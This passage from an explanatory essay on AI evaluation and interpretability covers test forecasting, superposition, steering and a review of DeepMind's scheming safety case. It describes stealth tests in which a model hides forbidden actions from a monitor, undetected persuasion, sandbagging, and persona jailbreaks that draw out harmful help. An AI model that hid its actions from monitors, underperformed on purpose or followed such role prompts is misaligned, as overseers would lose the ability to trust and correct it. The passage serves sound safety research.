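which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, in tests that included requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten prompts happen to come top.

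Testers may also want to know how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. They can estimate this from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each turned up once in 3,000 sessions, a rough estimate is that 12/3,000, or 0.4%, of further sessions would show a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses such counts to calculate an upper limit on this probability that stays valid whenever testing stops. The researchers checked the limit against the true figure by simulating 1,000 rounds of testing, each with 3,000 draws from 4,961 sessions whose failures they had already classified.

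All these calculations assume that the network's inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Three thousand trials without a failure on short questions therefore give no upper bound on the failure rate in long conversations.

### Same test results, different computations

The limits of testing are the basis of an argument that test results underdetermine what a network will do:

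1. Tests cover only some of the inputs that a network could receive.
2. Networks that compute in different ways can give the same answers on all of the tested inputs.
3. Networks that compute in different ways may give different answers on other inputs.
4. In use, a network will receive inputs unlike the tested ones.
5. Test results alone therefore do not settle how the network will behave in use.

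Two networks can use different computations and still give the same answers. For instance, networks that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream's axes agree on every input. Barez and colleagues describe models with identical input–output behaviour that rely on different computations, some robust and some brittle. If the models behaved identically on every input, the brittleness would never show, so their argument applies only to networks that agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others.

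Networks that agree on every test can in principle differ on other inputs, since one could add a special rule to a network for a single untested input. But training does not sample at random from all the networks that fit the tests, and experiments are needed to find out whether it reliably produces networks that also agree on untested inputs.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the kind of task that Geiger and colleagues also used. All the copies started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

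Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs of the usual kind, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for catching models that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to label a sentence as following from another whenever it reuses the same words. It gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like these, where guessing would score 50%. Every copy scored 98% or more on several kinds of pair where the shortcut gives the right answer.

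*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues compared the copies' weights. The copies that handled reused words correctly and those that failed lay in separate basins, regions of possible weights where the training error is low. Dividing the 100 copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as dividing them by HANS score.

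The experiment also shows a limit of explanation by origin. All 100 copies had the same objective, data and learning rule, so these cannot explain why one copy scored 0% and another 66.2%, though they may well explain why the shortcut was so common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training examples about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a copy reaches.

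Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that HANS is itself a behavioural test, since McCoy and colleagues found the differences from inputs and outputs alone. Whenever two accounts of a network predict different answers to some input, a tester can try that input, and adversarial testers search for such inputs. Internal studies also rely on a limited choice of inputs, as with the Mary-and-John circuits that failed on sentences with three people.

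Testing can keep narrowing the gap, but it helps most with shortcuts that someone already suspects. HANS, for example, targets shortcuts that its designers guessed models would learn. Automatic variation relies less on guesswork. *MERGE* (2025) makes small changes to the wording of test items and counts an item as solved only if the model is right on a required share of its variants. Once that share exceeds about half, most of the language-inference models do worse than on the original items. This can expose a fragile method that nobody has identified, but it does less to expose a model that can recognise a test or one that misbehaves only on a hidden trigger.

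### Why absence is harder to show

A failure on a test has more possible causes than a success. The model may lack the capability, but the prompt may also have been poor, or the model may have needed a tool or some practice. Mistral-7B, for example, looked unable to compare numbers in different notations until it had extra training. Each serious attempt that fails with better prompts, tools or further training makes it more likely that the capability is absent, but testers can never be sure that they have tried the right method.

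Google DeepMind faced this problem in 2025 when it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about its own deployment. It then argued from test results that the model did not meet these requirements.

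Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had six people examine this argument for about a day a week over three months. For each claim, they considered whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

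The same results can support one claim better than another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a certain test 95% of the time. A model with it might still fail 60% of the time, because it gives up early or handles the tools badly. A failure multiplies the odds that awareness is absent by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the odds were even before the test, the probability of absence rises from 50% to 61%.

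Many weak tests can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Eleven independent tests like this one would multiply the odds by about 157, and three would multiply them by about 4. DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the other two each tested a different ability. Barrett and colleagues therefore counted about three distinct tests. With the invented numbers, failing three independent tests would put the probability of absence at about 80%, and failing eleven would put it above 99%.

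They also point out that these tests record only what the model does, so a model that understood its situation but left the file alone would fail just like one that understood nothing. Most of the tests lasted a single session, so they could also miss awareness that builds up through memory.

The stealth tests had a different weakness, as Barrett and colleagues found that only two of the five gave DeepMind's claim real support. In these two, the model had to either carry out a forbidden action and hide the traces or phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. But in a test of influence over human decisions, models swayed people without detection 35–56% of the time, according to DeepMind's own results. Barrett and colleagues counted that test as weak evidence against the claim, though they thought it measured persuasion more than stealth.

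Barrett and colleagues write that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the formula for clean trials, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. Safety engineers have long faced this problem, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes deployment, and that developers should add other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how the organisation works.

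In their deliberately adversarial review, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They published no numerical estimates because they thought the probabilities too subjective. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the problems, including poor elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The overlap among the eleven tests is a stronger criticism, because anyone can check it by reading the test descriptions.

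### The model and the system around it

Barrett and colleagues also could not tell exactly what DeepMind claimed was safe. The safety case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. Nor was it clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model from the system that uses it. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A system is the software that calls the model. It may be as simple as a rule for choosing a token from those probabilities, or it may also run programs, rewrite prompts or pass work between several models. Only the system acts on the world, so its behaviour is what matters to users, and the whole network is just one component of it.

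An explanation of the network can therefore be correct and still leave out the cause of an action. Suppose a coding agent finds a password on Monday and saves it in a notes file, and another copy of the same model reads the file on Tuesday and uses the password. A study of Tuesday's activations could show how the second copy processed the note, but not why the note was there. Causes are harder to find when groups of agents are involved. Barrett and colleagues describe an organisation that runs many copies of a model, each with limited access. Together the copies might have nearly as much access as a network administrator, and if they could communicate, they might do things that none could do alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such groups to markets and flocks of birds, which are hard to understand by analysing their members individually.

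Depending on the system around it, a model can also cause harm without stealth or situational awareness. In one of the review's scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and the service later collapses under ordinary load. Barrett and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. Correctly finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme would not make such accidents less likely.

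Behavioural testing has an advantage here, because testers can run the complete system without understanding how its parts interact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that capability evaluations typically test systems already. However, the results apply to the particular arrangement tested. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers update the model after release, the results describe an earlier version. A new tool, a longer memory or more copies can also change what the system does, even if the network's weights stay the same.

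## Explaining behaviour by single neurons

Tests on a whole network may show that it relies on snow to recognise ski resorts, but not where inside the network this happens. Some researchers think the location can be as specific as one neuron. If so, "It called this picture a ski resort because its snow neuron was active" would be a true and useful part of an explanation. Neurons are also convenient because the network's design already defines them. A layer has infinitely many directions, and researchers have to find the relevant one before they can use it to explain a behaviour.

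### Face cells and population codes

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine", which held that perception depends on a fairly small number of active, highly selective neurons. Cells that respond to faces seemed to fit it. Later work on population codes emphasised what many cells represent together. In 1986, for example, Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that neurons in the motor cortex each respond to a wide range of arm movements, yet their combined activity predicts the direction of a movement well.

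*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recounts this history as a warning to people who study artificial networks. Lesions and stimulation confirmed that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception, but did not settle what those neurons compute. Three claims about a neuron are easy to confuse:

- it is selective, meaning that its activation depends on whether some particular thing is present;
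- it matters causally, meaning that changing its activation changes the behaviour;
- it has one role, meaning that it does the same job wherever the network uses it.

A neuron can affect behaviour without doing the job an experiment suggests it does. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes.

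### Matching units to labelled concepts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, measured selectivity in networks that classify pictures. The units in these networks are convolutional, which means that each one applies the same weights at every position in a picture and produces a map of activations. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures in which people have marked examples of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.
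2. For each unit, mark the regions where its activation is in its own top 0.5%.
3. Compare these regions with the regions labelled with each concept, by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and snow covers 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. But a unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts will score badly however selective it is. Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare. They also had people check the units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. People found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. Raters approved of the automatic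 labels for these units 71% of the time, compared with 91% for labels that people had written.

Many researchers use the simpler method of looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most and seeing what they have in common. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. It is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All three pictures that activate it fit both "pet" and "animal", so both labels look perfect. IoU also takes the other three pictures into account, and gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad. Only five, including IoU, reliably lowered the score in both cases.

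### Why the neuron axes are special

Interpretable neurons would be less interesting if most directions in representation space also matched a concept. To test whether they do, Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, rotated the axes at random and scored the 256 new directions in the same way. The new directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

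The rotation destroyed no information, because later weights can undo it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. AlexNet had therefore learned to align concepts with its neurons more closely than its accuracy required.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a likely reason. A layer has a privileged basis if something in the network's design treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately does this, which is why rotating the axes of the two-neuron network made no difference until its neurons passed through ReLU. The only changes of coordinates you can make before ReLU and undo afterwards are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

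A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that the technique lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### Selective units and important units

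Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class of pictures that activates it most, and μ₂ its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did on new pictures.

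A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, there was no sign that removing selective units did more harm than removing others.

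Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that rely heavily on a few units tend to generalise worse. They trained 200 networks on the same photographs and removed units in random order. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood this better than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels were even more fragile.

Other experiments found interpretable units whose removal does reduce performance. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a classifier that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to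 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the effect of removing larger groups.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the scene out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column helps to reconcile this with the earlier finding. The network relies on twenty units in this layer for almost all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, yet removing them barely changes its overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues measured importance by performance across all classes, which makes a unit that is vital to one class look unimportant.

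Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity for classes, whereas Bau and colleagues measured selectivity for visual concepts. A perfect tree detector is active on forests, parks and ski resorts, so its class selectivity may be close to zero. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes also tended to match a visual concept best. Morcos and colleagues had said that their results might not extend to units selective for features. Their experiment does show that we can't assume a unit matters just because it is active on only one class.

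Bau and colleagues also intervened on a network that generates pictures of churches. They set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed where they were, and the network filled in the parts that the trees had hidden. This is good evidence that the units help to produce trees, rather than just being active when trees appear. But this intervention, like most in the study, changed a group of units, so it supports explanations by small sets of neurons better than explanations by single neurons.

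### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron can affect a network's behaviour without having a single meaning. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues report that neurons corresponding to one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. The two-neuron network had a polysemantic neuron even though it could have had a separate neuron for each feature.

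In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own neuron. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more than n features, with some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference is rare when features are sparse (rarely active), because two sparse features are seldom active together. Many real features are probably sparse. For instance, few words in a text refer to any one famous person.

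Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with a very small network. It squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. With five features and a two-dimensional h, the number of features the trained network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. The same network without ReLU never stored more than two.

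### Three features at 120 degrees

Three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions form an equilateral triangle, so their directions lie 120 degrees apart. For features a, b and c these can be

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, the cosine of the 120 degrees between them. With zero bias, the reading for a is therefore a − 0.5b − 0.5c, where each letter stands for that feature's value, and the readings for b and c follow the same pattern.

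| True values of a, b, c | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the result is exact. If two are active, they weaken each other, and a weak one may be read as zero. If all three are fully active, they cancel and every reading is zero. Adding a constant of 0.5 to every reading would make the third row positive, but it would also change the first row to 1.5, 0, 0 and give all three features a reading of 0.5 when none was present.

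Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.7% of inputs. A network that instead gave a and b their own neurons and dropped c would go wrong on the 5% of inputs where c is active.

The two neurons that store the features each combine more than one of them. Neuron 1 holds a − 0.5b − 0.5c, and neuron 2 holds about 0.87(b − c). Ablation is therefore as confusing here as in the two-neuron network. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes the reading for a, but it also lowers the reading for b from 1 to 0.75 when b alone is active.

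In this network h passes through no nonlinear function, so its neurons have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with ReLU on the hidden neurons, with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stored one feature and the network did not represent the other five. When features were active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two neurons. When features were active 5% to 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. A single layer can therefore contain both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, so finding some neurons of one kind is little evidence about the rest.

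In later work on the same toy model, superposition does not preserve every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and describes a partial phase, in which the network stores some features with overlap and loses others. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), interference between features becomes substantial as the network stores more of them in the same space.

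Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks. They used artificial features in their experiments and knew in advance what each one was. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers turned to learned features and have since compared them with neurons directly. Superposition remains a good explanation of why polysemantic neurons would be common even with a privileged basis.

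### One neuron, four datasets

A neuron can also seem to have a single meaning because researchers tested it on too narrow a range of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated particular neurons in BERT. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three datasets. Among questions from Quora, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

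Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern often differed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between datasets. Sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other, so the top ten usually share something even if the neuron does not encode it. People are also good at seeing patterns. But the neurons did carry some meaning. The researchers examined pairs of a neuron and a common word, and in 1.9% of them the word became steadily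 more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, a far higher share than chance would produce.

The "neurons" in this study are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a special marker at the start of the text, not the units inside an MLP that the word usually refers to in a language model. No nonlinear function acts on these entries one by one before the next step, so there is little reason to expect them to line up with features. Consistent with this, random directions produced the illusion just as often, with patterns in 82% of their sets. The study is therefore only weak evidence against explaining behaviour by MLP neurons. It is stronger evidence against judging neurons by their top examples, which researchers also do for MLP neurons.

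### What a finding about one neuron supports

The obvious safeguard is to test a neuron's supposed meaning on inputs from a different dataset. Bau and colleagues did this with unit 150 of their scene classifier, which seemed to detect aeroplanes although its training images had no aeroplane labels. They used only the unit's peak activation to distinguish aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, and were right 85.6% of the time with both groups weighted equally. This supports the claim that the unit is selective for aeroplanes in photographs, but does not show what the classifier uses it for.

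A finding about a few units can explain a particular mistake when an intervention supports it. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a ski resort so that the classifier called it a bedroom. The change reduced the activation of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised that of units for beds, sofas and people's heads. The researchers had already shown that removing units of the first kind damages the recognition of ski resorts, so these shifts in activation are a reasonable account of how the attack worked. An explanation at the level of the whole network could include only the fact that it misclassified the altered picture.

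A short label can leave out much of a unit's role. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in a picture generator, doors appeared on buildings, in a style that suited each building. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The units' effect depends on what other units are doing at the same place in the picture.

It is much harder to show from single neurons that a network lacks a concept. One unit in a generator of kitchen pictures was active mostly when the picture contained a large window, but the network also drew large windows while that unit was inactive. Removing the 20 best tree units left almost half of the tree area in place. In the triangle above, no neuron belongs to b, yet the network can recover b perfectly when it occurs alone. Finding no neuron for a concept, or removing every neuron found for it, is therefore poor evidence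 that the network does not represent the concept.

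## Explaining behaviour by directions in representation space

Feature b in the triangle does have a direction of its own, (−½, √3/2). Explanations at the level of representation space refer to directions like this one. For instance, a language model might give a harmful answer because its activations had moved away from the direction associated with its usual helpful character. Whether most behaviours can be explained this way depends on how networks store features.

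### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions became prominent with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network learns for each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the embedding of "king" minus that of "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction. The activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, as in h = Wx in their toy model.

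The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks store features in this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish two versions:

- the weak version, that networks represent some of the features they use as directions;
- the strong version, that networks represent all of the features they use as directions.

A single counterexample refutes the strong version, though *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser form, "all or the vast majority", which a few counterexamples would not refute. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a curved feature is not one of the "some" it refers to.

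Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to test one specific claim at a time. The claim has to name a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a set of inputs D. M linearly represents f at l if there are weights W and a constant b such that, on average over D,

loss(Wh + b, f) ≤ ε

where h is the activation vector at l and ε is the error that the researchers will tolerate. For a feature that is either present or absent, this amounts to saying that a linear probe reaches a stated accuracy.

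All four choices can affect the answer. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test, which had items like "man is to king as woman is to queen", but fewer than 30% in a larger test. In two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives are mentioned together less often in the training text.

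Early linear probes of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, could tell whether a disc was black or white only 62–75% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and which colour moves next gives the disc's colour, so a model can represent both facts along directions and still have no direction for "black". The early probes did poorly because they tested for the wrong feature, though their results had looked like evidence of a non-linear representation.

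### Finding a direction and steering with it

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of activations. To find one for sarcasm, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations while the model gives sarcastic answers, and again while it gives sincere answers to the same questions.
2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other: v = μ₁ − μ₂.
3. Score a new activation vector h by its projection on v, which is h·v/|v|. A high score suggests sarcasm.
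4. Intervene while the model runs. Steering replaces h with h + αv for some chosen α. Ablation replaces it with h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Then compare the model's answers with its usual ones.

Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for sarcastic answers and (1, −1) for sincere ones. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A new vector (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, which is slightly closer to the sincere average's score. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

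Representation engineering uses this procedure to read and control high-level properties such as honesty or a character trait. Researchers choose the property first and don't need to know which neurons carry it or how the network computes it. Some train a probe to find the direction instead of taking the difference of means.

The best direction for reading a feature may differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose a layer stores two features as

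h = a(1, 0) + b(1, 0.1).

If b is equally common in both sets of inputs, the difference of means for a is (1, 0). Adding it raises a without changing b, but projecting on it gives a + b, which is a poor measure of a. A probe that measures a exactly needs the weights (1, −10), because h₁ − 10h₂ = a. That direction is about 84 degrees from (1, 0), and adding it to h would raise a by 101 and lower b by 100. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction for measuring a feature and the direction for changing it can be almost perpendicular. This may be one reason why steering along a highly accurate probe's direction can fail to change the model's behaviour reliably, a problem that Joshi and colleagues describe.

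### A direction for the assistant character

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but users can persuade them to play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged which answers played the role, and the researchers averaged the residual stream over those answers to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average of the role vectors.

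Lu and colleagues then used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model, while the same requests without a character succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful answers.

Constant steering also changes answers that were fine already, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

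h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula changes nothing. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

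The axis also helps to explain behaviour that nobody deliberately provoked. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A low projection onto the axis after one turn was correlated with more harmful answers on the next (0.39 to 0.52). The axis still leaves much unexplained. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

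### Principal components and neurons

Researchers can also look for directions without choosing a property first, for example by computing a layer's principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If two neurons always have equal activations, one principal component captures all of their variation, while each neuron alone captures half.

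Dey, Taylor and colleagues, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), compared principal components with neurons in the image classifier AlexNet. In its first fully connected layer, the top 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations, while it took 2,782 neurons to reach the same share. Principal components are defined to capture the most variance, so they must do at least as well as neurons on this measure, but the size of the gap shows how widely the layer's information is spread across neurons. Ablation is a fairer test, and in most layers, removing the highest-variance components harmed accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

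To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues ordered pictures along a component or a neuron and showed the series next to a shuffled copy to 22 people, who had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. This shows that people could see a progression, but not that they could say what it meant.

Zhou and colleagues had found that AlexNet's neurons match labelled concepts much better than random directions do. The two results are compatible, since principal components are far from random. But principal components are perpendicular to each other, so they cannot outnumber the neurons. In the triangle of three features, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the principal components are arbitrary and need not align with any feature.

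### Decodable information and used information

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. The central objection to explaining behaviour by directions is that the network may not use what the probe reads. The direction for b in the two-neuron network was an artificial example, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives real examples. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Researchers can also decode the category of an object from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of those activity patterns predict how the person will categorise the object.

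Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address a related worry, that the probe has learned the property by itself. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict the labels. The network was not trained on the random labels, so any success on new sentences comes from the probe memorising each word's label. If a probe for parts of speech is 97% accurate and its control is 92% accurate, the 5-point difference is weak evidence that the network organises words by part of speech. A simpler probe with scores of 95% and 60% would give stronger evidence. But even a perfect result would not show that the network uses the information.

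Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, directly tests whether a network uses a property that can be decoded from its activations. The researcher finds a direction that predicts the property, removes it from the activations, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property. If the network's predictions stay the same, it did not need the linearly decodable information. If they get worse, the researcher has to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may do harm. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was not a reliable guide to how much the property mattered to the network's predictions.

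Many researchers now change a feature's value instead of deleting it. In 2024, Geiger and colleagues extended their swapping method from sets of neurons to directions. They rotate the axes of the representation space, replace some of the rotated coordinates with those from another input, and rotate back. In the two-neuron network, the right rotation turns the activations into the values of a and b. When only b is present, the output is 0. Copying the value of a from an input where only a is present changes the output to 1, as it should if the network uses a. Copying the value of b from that input leaves the output at 0.

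### Why steering does not reveal the mechanism

A successful intervention supports only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues separate three questions, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: whether two things are correlated, whether changing one changes the other, and whether one particular outcome would have been different. The correlation between the Assistant Axis and harmful answers addresses the first question. The capping experiment addresses the second, for the prompts and models that Lu and colleagues tested. It does not establish that a low projection caused a particular harmful answer, which is the third question.

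Even for the tested prompts, several mechanisms could explain the result of the capping experiment. Capping might make the model less able to maintain any role, so that it stops playing the character who would have helped. It might instead make the model more cautious about harm without affecting role-playing, if the axis includes a component for caution. Capping would also make the model worse at playing a harmless pirate under the first explanation, but not under the second. The reduction of nearly 60% is consistent with both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends using such differences by stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

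Steering also shows only how the later layers use a direction, not how the earlier layers produced the original value. A strong push can put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far away from the assistant end of the axis, the models began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This effect may have little to do with how the models normally use the axis.

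### Directions for words the model could say

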